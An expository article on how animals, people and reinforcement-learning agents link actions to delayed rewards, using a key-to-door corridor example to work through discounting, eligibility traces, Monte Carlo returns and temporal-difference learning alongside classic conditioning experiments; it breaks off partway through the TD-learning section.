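# Delayed reward and internal models: how agents link present actions to later payoffs

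## Agents, rewards and the delay between them

A delayed reward reaches an agent some time after the action that helped cause it. A farmer sows in spring and harvests in autumn, and a rat presses a lever and gets food ten seconds later. For the agent to do better next time, something has to link the reward to that action, but by the time the reward arrives, the agent has done many other things that could equally have caused it.

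Psychologists have studied how animals learn from reward since the late nineteenth century, and they use the term "reinforcement" where computer scientists use "reward". Computer scientists study the subject in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error, with a number as its only feedback. In both fields, an agent is the animal, person or program that chooses the actions. Reward here means the number the agent receives for its behaviour at each step, and reinforcement delay means the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the reward it helped produce.

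### The loop, and a corridor with a key

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The action also changes the agent's surroundings, called the environment, so the next observation depends partly on what the agent has just done. Because of this change, an action can bring no immediate reward but still put the agent in a position to earn a lot later.

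In a simple example, an agent walks down a corridor in eleven steps, numbered 0 to 10. At step 0 it can take a key, for a reward of −1, or leave it, for a reward of 0. At each of steps 1 to 9 it receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it does. At step 10 it reaches a door and receives a reward of 10 if it has the key and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Reward with the key | Reward without the key |
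|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 to 9 | 0 or 1 each, 4.5 in all on average | 0 or 1 each, 4.5 in all on average |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average total | 13.5 | 4.5 |

The random payments in the middle are the same on average in both columns, so they don't affect the comparison. Taking the key loses 1 immediately but gains 10 later, for a net gain of 9. An agent that considered only the reward for the current step would never take the key.

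The corridor is a simplified version of the key-to-door task, a standard test that Hung and colleagues (2018) used in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* to study learning over long delays. Their agent can pick up a key in the first phase, collects apples for small rewards in the second, and can open a door in the third if it has the key. Raposo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* that a long delay is difficult mainly when unrelated rewards, such as those from the apples, arrive during it. In the version that Zheng and colleagues (2021) used in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, the key phase lasts 15 steps, the apple phase 90 and the door phase 15, and opening the door gives a reward of 10. The corridor is shorter and its door opens by itself, so only one decision matters. It also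 adds a penalty for taking the key, so the immediate reward favours leaving it behind.

### State, policy and return

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what comes next. In the corridor, the state consists of the agent's position and whether it has the key, because an agent with the key at step 5 has a different future from one without it. This gives 21 states, one at step 0 and two at each of the ten steps after it. When the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. To specify one, a designer lists the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given a state and an action, the rewards, and a discount factor (explained below).

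An agent does not always observe the full state. Zheng and colleagues' task includes a signal that is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not. Without that signal, two different states would look the same to the agent. Researchers call such a problem partially observable. A good choice may then depend on what the agent has seen before as well as what it sees now.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes and remembers. The rule may involve chance. In the corridor, a policy that takes the key with probability *p* earns 4.5 + 9*p* on average, so the best policy always takes the key.

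To compare policies at all, one needs a single number for a whole stretch of rewards. This number is the return, the total of the rewards from some step onwards, often with later ones counted for less. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $T$ for the last step, and γ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The discounted return from step $t$ is then

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T .$$

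A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Every reward counts in full when $\gamma = 1$, and only the present one counts when $\gamma = 0$. Reinforcement learning usually aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes.

At step 0 with γ = 0.9, the door's reward of 10 has a discounted value of 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, so taking the key is still better than skipping it, by about 2.5. With γ = 0.5, the door's discounted value is about 0.01, and skipping the key is better. Whoever sets γ therefore partly decides which behaviour is good.

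### Late, rare, noisy, and late to be reported

People use the phrase "delayed reward" for several different problems. Kaelbling (1996), in *Delayed Reward*, describes a learner that takes a long sequence of actions with insignificant reinforcement and then reaches a state with high reinforcement. Many tasks fit this description, but it combines late rewards with rare ones, and the two cause different problems.

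Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure delay by the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome, and they give two reasons why that number can be large. Sometimes an early action leads to reward only if the right later actions follow it. In their example, the original key-to-door task, a key is useless to an agent that never opens the door. In other cases, such as the corridor with its automatic door, nothing the agent does in the meantime matters much, and it simply has to wait. The agent must then learn to ignore a string of irrelevant decisions, which is hard because most methods give more credit to actions closer to the reward.

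A reward is rare when the agent's actions seldom affect it. A slot machine that pays on one pull in ten thousand has a rare reward with no delay. In the corridor, the agent collects something on about half of its steps, but the reward that should decide its behaviour still comes ten steps late. Rarity mainly hinders exploration, which means trying actions to find out what they do. Pignatelli and colleagues usefully distinguish exploration from learning from its results, and an agent can fail at either. An agent that stumbles on the key and then the door owes its first success to exploration, but it may still learn nothing from that success. In chess, the reward is both late and rare because the only result comes at the end, and cases like this may be why the two problems so often share a name.

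Noise is variation in reward that is unrelated to the action being judged. It is mild in the corridor, where the nine random payments have a standard deviation of 1.5, against an effect of 9, and the luckiest run without the key only equals the unluckiest run with it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard and colleagues, 2020) describes a much noisier case. The agent collects ten apples, which are worth either 1 each or 10 each depending on the run, for a total of 10 or 100. Getting the key and opening the door adds 1. If the learner judges a run by how far its total lies above or below the average of 55, a run with the key and the door scores +46 when the apples are good and −44 when they are bad, while a run without them scores +45 or −45. The key's effect of 1 is tiny beside the difference of 90 between good and bad apples, and Mesnard and colleagues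 report that the policy never learns to start picking up the key. If good and bad apples are equally likely, it would take about 16,000 runs with the key and the door, and as many without, for the difference of 1 to amount to two standard errors.

An agent may also earn a reward but receive it only later. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a reward collection delay and distinguishes it from the chess case, where the designer puts all the reward into the final step because a sensible reward for each move is hard to devise. According to Liotet, a collection delay usually slows learning without changing how well the agent performs in the end. An experiment by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, is consistent with this. They put a buffer between agent and environment that delayed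 rewards, observations or actions by a set number of steps, and the two learning algorithms they tried seemed less sensitive to late rewards than to late observations or actions. This is plausible because an agent with late observations acts on outdated information at every step, whereas an agent with late rewards still observes its current state.

Matching rewards to actions is harder when a late report doesn't show which step it belongs to. Suppose the charge of 1 for the key is reported only at step 3. If the report is marked as belonging to step 0, the agent can correct its records fully. If it is unmarked (Liotet calls such delays anonymous), the agent sees a loss at step 3 and may attribute it to its action at that step. A rat waiting for food it has already earned also faces an anonymous delay, because the food doesn't show which action earned it. When the delay is anonymous, a late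 report and a late reward pose much the same problem to the learner.

### The credit-assignment problem

In a game of chess, White might weaken a pawn at move 12 with little apparent effect, then lose forty moves later because of that pawn. The only reward is a single number for the loss, which doesn't indicate which of White's fifty-odd moves the learner should make less often.

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described this difficulty in general terms, using chess and draughts as examples. Success in these games is clearly defined, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted by Pignatelli and colleagues). Minsky asked how a learner can distribute the credit for a success among all of them. Working out which earlier actions a reward should strengthen, and by how much, is called the credit-assignment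 problem. The same problem arises when assigning blame for a failure.

Minsky considered dividing the credit for a win equally among the decisions that led to it, so that each of a million decisions would receive a millionth. He thought this would work only if the decisions were largely independent of one another. He pointed to an early program that tried to learn to write other programs by reinforcing individual instructions whenever the whole program worked. It took about a thousand times longer than chance alone would have.

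The corridor shows how dividing credit equally can mislead. If we split the door's reward of 10 evenly among the eleven actions, taking the key receives about 0.91. This is less than the 1 the agent loses by taking it, so the key looks like a slight net loss. The other ten actions also receive 0.91 each, although they had no influence on the door. All actions available after step 0 are equally good, so these ten are all optimal, but none deserves credit for the 10. Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar example, in which only the first choice affects the result, to show that knowing which actions are optimal is not enough to know which ones mattered.

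Equal shares are still widely used. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys credit assignment in the training of language models. A common practice is to score the final answer and apply the same correction to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output. Zhang calls this crude but serviceable for short outputs. It works much less well when the model acts as an agent over 10 to more than 100 turns, each with a call to an outside tool such as a search engine or a code runner. One wrong call at turn 3 can spoil the result, and dozens of correct later actions then receive the same penalty. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and the only reward was for success or failure at the end.

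In the corridor, a learner could simply keep two averages of its reward, one for runs in which it took the key and one for runs in which it skipped it. The gap of 9 would show within a few runs. This works because there is only one decision to track. With a choice of thirty moves at each of fifty turns, the learner can't keep such a tally and has to link its moves to the later reward in some other way.

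### Strengthening what came before, or representing what lies between

One kind of learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did before a reward, without needing to know why the reward came. Suppose such a learner loses 1 when it picks up a key and gains 10 when it opens a door ten steps later. It becomes more likely to pick up the key again only if the effect of the reward reaches back ten steps and outweighs the effect of the immediate loss.

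Another kind of agent represents what happens between the action and the reward. It has learned that taking the key leads to having it, that it keeps the key as it moves down the corridor, and that reaching the door with the key gives a reward of 10. From this it can compute the total reward, −1 + 10, before it moves. If it learned these facts elsewhere, it can take the key on its first run, even though it has never been rewarded for doing so.

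Researchers distinguish model-free agents, which choose actions from stored values or habits, from model-based agents, which compute the consequences of their actions with a world model. A world model is an internal representation that predicts what state follows a given state and action. Many agents fall between these two extremes. An agent that has stored a value of 9 for "take the key" is model-free because it computes no consequences, but that value is a prediction of a reward ten steps away, so the agent can still account for the reward when it chooses.

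To link an action to a later reward, an agent can store eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent actions, and value functions, which predict the return from a state or an action. It can also store memories of earlier observations, successor representations (tables of how often each later state should follow from the present one), and world models.

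## Learning from reward alone: closeness in time and eligibility traces

The simplest reward learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it was doing when a reward arrived. Edward Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, called this the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur. Discomfort with the same timing weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort has a greater effect. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) still treats the principle as foundational, but adds that reward may also make behaviour less varied, though experiments disagree about this.

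Such a learner doesn't need to expect anything. Eliot Hearst, a later psychologist, explains that in Thorndike's account the reward stamps in only a bond between a situation and a response, and the animal does not learn that the response leads to the reward.

In a program, the learner keeps a number for each action in each situation, called the action's strength. After every step it adds α × *r* to the strength of the action it just took, where *r* is the reward and α is a small positive number called the learning rate. In the corridor, the door's reward of 10 strengthens only the final step through the door, so the learner settles on leaving the key behind.

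Thorndike knew the law depended on the word "closely". He imagined four boxes in which the door opened 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds after a cat turned a button. He expected the cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last. He also thought an electric shock 10 or 20 seconds after an act would have little or no effect on it.

### Rats, levers and late food

Rats do better than that with food. Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, put hungry rats in a chamber with two levers. Each press of one lever delivered a sugar pellet after 0, 10 or 20 seconds, depending on the rat's group, and the other lever did nothing. Both levers stayed available throughout, and no light or tone marked the wait. The study was about brain damage, but it included 24 control rats, eight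 per delay, that had the surgery without the damage.

Over 14 half-hour sessions, all three control groups learned to press the working lever more than the inactive one. The groups with a delay learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower rate of pressing. Cardinal and Cheung cite earlier work in which normal rats learned with delays of 32 seconds, or 64 seconds if they had already spent time in the chamber.

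The time between a rat's latest press and food was sometimes well under the nominal 10 or 20 seconds, because a rat that pressed again while waiting could receive the pellet from its first press shortly after its second. The lower final rate is also hard to interpret, because the rats may never have fully learned that pressing produced food, or they may have learned it but valued late food less.

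A delay can also change how often rewards arrive, and that change alone might reduce responding. *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* describes experiments that controlled for this by matching the rate and spacing of rewards between immediate and delayed conditions. Two animals had to coordinate their responses to earn a reward, and these coordinated responses still became less frequent as the delay grew.

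A delay of a few seconds matters so much partly because other things are closer in time to the food than the lever press is. Cheung and Cardinal (2005), in *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, argue that the chamber itself competes with the press for credit, because the rat still sees and smells the chamber when the pellet drops. This would explain why spending time in the chamber beforehand, without food, helps, because the rat has already learned that the chamber does not predict food.

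They tested the idea with rats that had damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that helps animals represent their surroundings. If surroundings compete for credit, delay should reduce pressing less in these rats, and it did. They pressed less than the controls when food was immediate, about as much with a 10-second delay, and slightly more with a 20-second delay, although the last difference was not significant by itself. The damaged rats also experienced slightly shorter gaps between press and food, so competition from the surroundings may not fully explain the result.

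### Credit for the wrong action

An animal's own behaviour can also compete for credit. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner set a clock to give hungry pigeons five seconds' access to food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads from side to side.

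Skinner's explanation follows from the law of effect. Whatever the bird happens to be doing when food appears, it then does more often, so it is more likely to be doing the same thing when food next appears. This works best when the intervals between feedings are short, because a pigeon behaves in much the same way two seconds after each feeding but in many different ways after ten seconds. Even after the food stopped, one bird that had learned to hop from side to side made more than 10,000 further hops before the habit faded.

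The main rival to this account, according to Timberlake and Lucas (1985), is the stimulus-substitution hypothesis, which they trace to Staddon and Simmelhag (1971). It holds that anything that reliably signals food comes to evoke the actions that food itself evokes, such as pecking, and that no accidental reward is necessary. Accidental reward should give each bird its own ritual, whereas substitution should make the birds behave alike. Skinner continued to favor accidental reward, and the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* quotes his later remark that food every twenty seconds soon produces a ritual of "unpredictable topography", meaning that its form varies. If he was right, the pigeons made the error that a learner relying on closeness in time has to make when its actions and rewards are unrelated.

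People searching for a new movement make similar errors at much shorter delays. In *The discovery of novel actions is affected by very brief reinforcement delays*, Walton, Thirkettle and colleagues (2013) asked 51 students to find a hidden target with a joystick. The target covered 0.91% of the joystick's range, and a tone or a flash followed each hit after 0, 75, 150, 225, 300 or 375 milliseconds. To finish, a student had to score 15 hits within one second. Even at 75 milliseconds, the students moved the joystick further after first finding the target than they did with no delay, and 41 of the 51 needed more signals to finish.

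In a second experiment with 27 students and a time limit, the number of hits rose reliably only at delays of 150 milliseconds or more. Tones worked better than flashes this time. Walton and colleagues suggest that this is because the brain processes sound faster than vision, which adds a small delay to the flash.

Differences between the tasks help explain the gap between 75 milliseconds and the rats' 20 seconds. In the joystick task, a moving hand has left the target by the time a late signal arrives, so the signal coincides with the wrong position. The student also has to hold the stick over the target, and late feedback makes that harder even for someone who has learned roughly where the target is. A rat already knows how to press a lever and only has to learn that pressing brings a reward.

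### When there is no doubt about the cause

So far, the learner could plausibly have credited a reward to the wrong thing. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026) removed this ambiguity by showing people which choice each reward came from. People chose repeatedly between two of six colours or patterns, each worth a different number of points. They saw part of the points for a choice immediately and the rest one trial later, after their next choice. Both parts counted equally towards the payment at the end of the study, so nobody had a reason to prefer early points.

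People nevertheless gave the immediate points 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed ones in the first study (87 people) and 1.4 times as much in the second (90 people). In the first study, they chose correctly 88% of the time when the better option also had the larger immediate part, but only 53% of the time, barely above chance, when it had the smaller one. The bias grew with practice. It also appeared among 57 people who first watched someone else make 63 choices, so it doesn't depend on feeling that one caused the points.

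A program could correct its records fully from late points marked in this way, but many people evidently can't, or don't. This bias is an average, though. When Cotet and colleagues fitted several learning models to data from 263 people across four studies, the model that treated immediate and delayed feedback equally fit a third of them best. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of delay from that of distraction, because another choice always came between the first part of the points and the second.

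### Learned taste aversion

Walton and colleagues describe a long debate over whether delay itself impairs learning, because the memory of an action decays, or whether the actions and events in between do. Learned taste aversion is the hardest case for either view to explain. A rat that falls ill after drinking something with a new flavour often learns to avoid that flavour from a single experience, and it can do so even when the illness comes hours later.

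These delays are much longer than any in the lever experiments. If the credit available to an action falls by 19% each second, about 12% remains after ten seconds. After an hour, the remaining fraction has more than 300 zeros after the decimal point. A slower decay can keep 12% for an hour, but it also keeps more than 99% after ten seconds. Almost everything the rat did in the minutes before it fell ill would then receive far more blame than the drink.

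In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that produced a flash and a click at each lick. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, and the shocked rats did the reverse. Both groups had experienced the same signals at the same time, so closeness in time cannot explain the difference.

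Thorndike had allowed for something like this when he qualified the law of effect by saying that some responses connect with a situation more readily than others, though he admitted that this was hard to illustrate. A rat seems predisposed to associate illness with what it has tasted. This also makes the interference view more plausible, since a rat may see, hear and do a great deal in the hours after a drink but taste very little, so few other tastes compete for the association. However, the predisposition is specific to food and illness, and would not help a rat in the corridor connect a key with a door.

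### Eligibility traces

A more general remedy is to keep a record of recent actions until the reward comes. Cardinal and Cheung point out that an animal needs some trace of its action when late food arrives, whether the food strengthens a habit or teaches the animal that the action produces food. In their experiment with rats, damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, hindered learning when food was late but not when it came at once. This suggests that the core helps rats learn from delayed reward, though it could do so by keeping a record of past actions or by predicting the coming reward.

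In a program, the record is the eligibility trace. The learner keeps a second number, *e*, beside the strength *w* of each action in each situation. At every step it multiplies all the traces by a decay factor *d* between 0 and 1, and then adds 1 to the trace of the action it has just taken:

$$e_t(a) = d\,e_{t-1}(a) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the action taken at step } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

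When a reward $r_t$ arrives, the learner changes every strength in proportion to its trace:

$$w(a) \leftarrow w(a) + \alpha\, r_t\, e_t(a).$$

When *d* = 0, this is the simple law-of-effect learner again. Textbooks usually write *d* as the product of the discount factor γ and a second number, λ. If both are 0.9, *d* is 0.81.

In the corridor, the trace for taking the key starts at 1 and decays to 0.81¹⁰, or about 0.12, by the time the agent reaches the door. The door's reward of 10 therefore adds about 1.2 to the credit for taking the key, slightly more than the immediate loss of 1. The random rewards on the way add an average of about 1.8 to the credit for whichever choice the agent made at step 0. Taking the key therefore earns an average credit of 2.0 per run and skipping it earns 1.8, so a learner that compares the two will eventually take the key.

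The margin is small. If the door were one step further away, its credit to the key would fall to 0.98, and the learner would go back to leaving the key behind. Lowering *d* from 0.81 to 0.79 would have the same effect. Even in the original corridor, the random rewards give the credit for step 0 a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the difference between the two choices is only 0.2. That difference reaches two standard errors after about 80 runs with the key and 80 without.

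The exponential shape is convenient because the learner stores only one number per action and doesn't need to record when the action happened. It also resembles animal behavior. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients* measured how the likelihood that rats would repeat a response depended on the time between that response and a reward, and fitted the results with the curve $ce^{-\lambda t}+b$. Here *t* is the time from response to reward, λ is the rate of decay (a different quantity from the textbook λ above), and *b* is the baseline chance of repeating the response.

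### Traces that peak later

An exponential trace always gives the most credit to the most recent action. At the corridor's door, the action at step 9 has a trace of 0.81, nearly seven times the key's, although it had no influence on the reward. The problem is worse in a brain or a neural network, where the same connection is active repeatedly. Its trace adds all of this activity into a single number, so when a late signal arrives, the learning rule cannot separate the activity that mattered from what came after it.

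Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, replace the single trace with a chain of *n* traces, modelled on the chains of chemical reactions in cells. Activity *h* enters the first trace, each trace feeds the next, and all of them leak at the same rate α (here a leak rate, not the learning rate):

$$\dot h^1 = -\alpha h^1 + h, \qquad \dot h^k = -\alpha h^k + h^{k-1}.$$

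The dot means rate of change over time. Only the last trace in the chain affects learning. After a brief burst of activity, it rises and then falls in proportion to $t^{\,n-1}e^{-\alpha t}$, peaking at $t=(n-1)/\alpha$. If the signal's delay *T* is known, setting α to (*n* − 1)/*T* makes the trace peak when the signal arrives. More stages make the peak narrower.

In the corridor, with one unit of time per step, the ten-stage cascade tuned to a delay of 10 roughly reverses the order of credit.

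| Action at step | Steps before the door | Exponential trace (*d* = 0.81) | Ten-stage cascade, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the key) | 10 | 12% | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 15% | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 35% | 18% |
| 9 | 1 | 81% | under 0.001% |

The key now receives the most credit, but the action right after it receives almost as much, so ten stages still don't clearly separate neighbouring steps. The tuning also means that the cascade for the key is at zero when the agent loses 1 for taking it, so the learner never counts that loss against the key. This does no harm when the door gives a reward of 10, but if the reward were 0.5, the learner would keep taking the key at a net loss.

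Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues first tested their cascades on image recognition. They showed the network a new image every 200 milliseconds and gave the correction for each one after a delay. On handwritten digits, a standard trace worked with delays of up to 2 seconds, or ten images, but failed at 4 seconds. Cascades with more stages kept accuracy high with delays of up to 10 seconds. On small colour photographs, the standard trace lost accuracy at every delay they tried.

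They also trained agents on simple games by reinforcement learning. The agents could still solve two easy control tasks with long delays and few stages. But in a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, agents using the cascades scored at most half as much as those with a perfect memory, even at the shortest delay. These agents did not learn from delayed reward alone, because a second network that predicted returns was trained without any delay.

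Some brain regions do seem to have traces with a built-in delay. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues cite experiments in which connections changed most when a signal followed the activity by 120 milliseconds in the cerebellum and by 2 seconds in the striatum. A trace that peaks at a fixed time suits a process with a fixed delay, such as the time it takes to see the result of a movement, but is less suited to linking a key to a door that might be ten steps away today and fifty tomorrow.

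### Crediting every action with everything that follows

The other fix that needs no prediction is to remove the decay. The learner records the whole run, waits for it to end, and credits each action with the full return from that step onwards. Researchers call this Monte Carlo learning because it estimates an action's value by averaging over random samples.

When the agent takes the key, that action is credited with −1, the random rewards that follow and the full 10. The total averages 13.5, compared with 4.5 for skipping the key. Every later action in a successful run is also credited with the full 10, although none of them caused it. This error cancels out over many runs if the agent's later choices don't depend on whether it has the key. Each action available at step 5, for example, is then equally likely to occur in a run with the key. Only the choice at step 0 still makes a difference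 on average, and that difference is 9.

The average is correct for any length of delay, but the noise grows with every unrelated reward in between, because the variances of independent rewards add. Each reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25, so the sum of the corridor's nine rewards has a standard deviation of 1.5, well below the key's gain of 9.

With 900 random rewards in the corridor, the standard deviation is 15. The key is still worth exactly 9, but a run with it can easily score lower than a run without it. The difference now reaches two standard errors after about 22 runs of each kind. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant rewards, so with 90,000 random rewards, where the standard deviation is 150, it is about 2,200.

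An eligibility trace does not solve this problem. In the corridor with 900 random rewards, a decay of 0.81 leaves the key with effectively no trace at the door. A decay of about 0.998 would preserve the original 12%, but it would also give substantial weight to hundreds of random rewards. The difference in credit between taking and skipping the key would still be only 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the learner would need roughly 9,000 runs with the key and 9,000 without it to detect the difference. Because the reward that depends on the key comes last, the decay shrinks it more than it shrinks most of the random rewards.

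Monte Carlo learning also happens only after a run ends. An agent in the corridor learns nothing until step 10, and an animal whose life does not divide into runs has no obvious point at which to add up its rewards.

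## Learned predictions that stand in for a reward still to come

A Monte Carlo learner has to wait for the reward itself, and every unrelated reward on the way adds noise. An agent that can predict the reward can learn before it arrives. If some event reliably comes before food, the agent can take that event as a sign that food is coming and strengthen whatever it did just beforehand.

### Cues that become rewarding

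In 1934 the psychologist Wolfe ran rats through a T-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm, holding them in a box partway along. Grindle (2005), in *Human Learning When Reinforcement Is Delayed*, reports that the rats could still learn the correct arm when they were held for 20 minutes. Rats can learn to press a lever for delayed food only if the delay is no more than about a minute.

Clark Hull offered an explanation in 1943. A rat that chose the correct arm always went straight from the delay box to food, so the look and smell of that box became rewarding in their own right. Getting into the box then immediately rewarded the correct choice. Psychologists call such a cue a conditioned reinforcer. Wolfe trained chimpanzees to pull a handle for tokens, which they could put into a slot machine to get grapes, and they worked as fast for the tokens as for food.

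If Hull was right, rats should do much worse when the delay box is the same whichever alley they choose. Grice tested this in 1948 with a maze that had a black alley and a white alley, which swapped sides at random between trials. Both led to the same grey delay box, so rats waited in the same surroundings whether they had chosen correctly or not. Delays now usually caused large deficits, though the rats still learned something.

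Kenneth Spence attributed this remaining learning to cues the experimenter had failed to remove, such as the feel of the rat's own movements. He predicted that even a brief delay would prevent learning if there were no such cues. The prediction is hard to test, because one can always propose another cue inside the animal. Critchfield and Lattal came close to testing it in 1993 by replacing the lever with a light beam, which an animal could break without touching or hearing anything. The animals still learned with a 30-second delay. They could see and feel themselves move, so the result does not refute Spence's prediction, but the prediction can be true only if these rather faint cues are enough for learning.

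A cue can maintain behaviour that a delay would otherwise weaken. In experiments that Grindle reviews, pigeons kept pecking a key at nearly the usual rate when a light stayed on throughout a 10-second wait for food, but pecked far less when a wait of 5 or 10 seconds had no signal. Schaal and Branch found that changing the key's colour for half a second sustained pecking despite a 9-second delay, while an unsignalled delay of one second reduced it sharply. The half-second signal did not maintain pecking when the delay was 27 seconds, but pecking gradually recovered as the researchers lengthened the signal to fill the wait.

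Cues also help animals learn which choice to make. Cronin (1980) found that pigeons could not learn whether to peck a red or a green key when food came 60 seconds after the correct peck. They learned quickly if correct and incorrect pecks turned on lights of different colours that stayed on until the wait ended.

### What a cue adds to what the animal already expects

An experiment by Egger and Miller in 1962 shows that occurring close to food is not enough to make a cue rewarding. They gave rats two signals before food, with the second starting half a second after the first. The rats later pressed a bar more often for the first signal than for the second, although the second was closer to the food. Egger and Miller then trained rats in the same way but sometimes presented the first signal alone, without food. Only the second signal was then an effective reward, because it had become the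 better predictor of food. In the original arrangement, the rats could already predict the food from the first signal, so the second added no information.

Edmund Fantino's delay-reduction hypothesis, from 1969, makes a similar idea quantitative. A cue is rewarding to the extent that it shortens the expected wait for food. Suppose a pigeon can peck either of two keys, A and B, and each eventually turns on its own cue. Let $T$ be the average time to food from the start of the choice, and let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the waits that remain once each cue appears. The predicted share of pecks on key A is

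$$\frac{T-t_A}{(T-t_A)+(T-t_B)}.$$

If the cues for keys A and B appear equally often, after an average of 30 seconds, and food follows A's cue by 10 seconds and B's by 20, then the average wait for food, $T$, is 45 seconds and the pigeon should give key A 58% of its pecks. If the cues take an average of 300 seconds to appear, the share falls to 51%, because each cue then shortens the expected wait by about 300 seconds and the 10-second difference between them has little effect.

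Austen and Sanderson (2019), in *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning*, give some support to this emphasis on waiting time. A longer cue before food usually means both a longer wait and less food per minute of cue, so they separated the two by giving mice food partway through the cue. In the experiment where every cue included this extra food, the wait affected how often the mice checked the food tray, but the rate of food had no detectable effect. This result doesn't show how hard the mice would work to obtain a cue, though.

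*Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* describes the 2026 experiments in which pairs of pigeons had to peck within half a second of each other to earn food. Coordination generally held up better when a signal accompanied the delay. Delay reduction predicts this result because the signal marks the point at which food becomes close. Simple pairing of the signal with food predicts it too, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

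Some cues help animals learn from delayed rewards even though the cues have no value themselves. *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) describes experiments in which Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas picked rats up immediately after they chose an arm of a maze, then fed them 60 seconds later if the choice had been correct. The rats learned well. With a 2-minute delay, a two-second light or burst of noise worked even better than handling, and rats given no such event failed to learn. Because the event followed both right and wrong choices, it could not have made the right choice more rewarding. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a surprising event marks the preceding action in memory, so the animal is more likely to recall that action when food arrives. Learning was slower when the event came 30 seconds after the choice, which rules out the idea that the event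 merely kept the rats alert.

The evidence for marking is mixed. Edgar found no sign of it in eight experiments with pigeons, then found clear signs in three experiments that used a different procedure. Grindle compared marking with conditioned reinforcement in children with autism who were learning to match items and received rewards after a 5-second delay. With improved teaching methods, both worked equally well, and both were better than a delay with no signal. Marking helped in only one of four experiments with adults. Some of the benefit of a signal in the pigeon experiments may therefore come from better memory for the peck, but the token's learned value still seems necessary to explain why a chimpanzee works for it.

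### A value for every state

A computer program can use a number as a conditioned reinforcer. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) describes a learner with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. Part of the critic is fixed and registers rewards. The other part learns to predict future rewards, and the critic uses these predictions to score each action right after the actor takes it. The actor can then learn from immediate scores alone and still improve its long-term results.

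What the critic tries to predict is the value of a state, meaning the expected return from that state if the agent keeps to its present policy. The return from step $t$ is the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next step. Averaging both sides over everything that chance might bring gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\,\right].$$

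Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The equation relates each value only to the next reward and the next value, so an agent can check each prediction after one step instead of waiting for the end of the run.

With γ = 1, the state at the corridor's door is worth 10 if the agent has the key. One step earlier it is worth 10.5, because the agent still has one random reward to collect, and at step 1 it is worth 14.5. Without the key, step 1 is worth 4.5.

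An agent that doesn't know these values can learn them by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step it computes the TD error, which is the difference between what the step revealed and what it had predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

It then moves the old prediction a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new one by adding $\alpha\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$. Barto notes that such predictions are recollections of what followed similar situations in the past. They work only if situations recur and the agent can recognise them, and they are easiest to learn while the policy stays the same.

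Suppose a trainer has started the agent at step 1 many times, sometimes with the key and sometimes without, until its values for the rest of the corridor are accurate. The agent then begins at step 0, where it has always left the key and expects 4.5. The first time it takes the key, the TD error is −1 + 14.5 − 4.5 = +9. This equals what taking the key is worth, and the agent receives the correction immediately, ten steps before the door.

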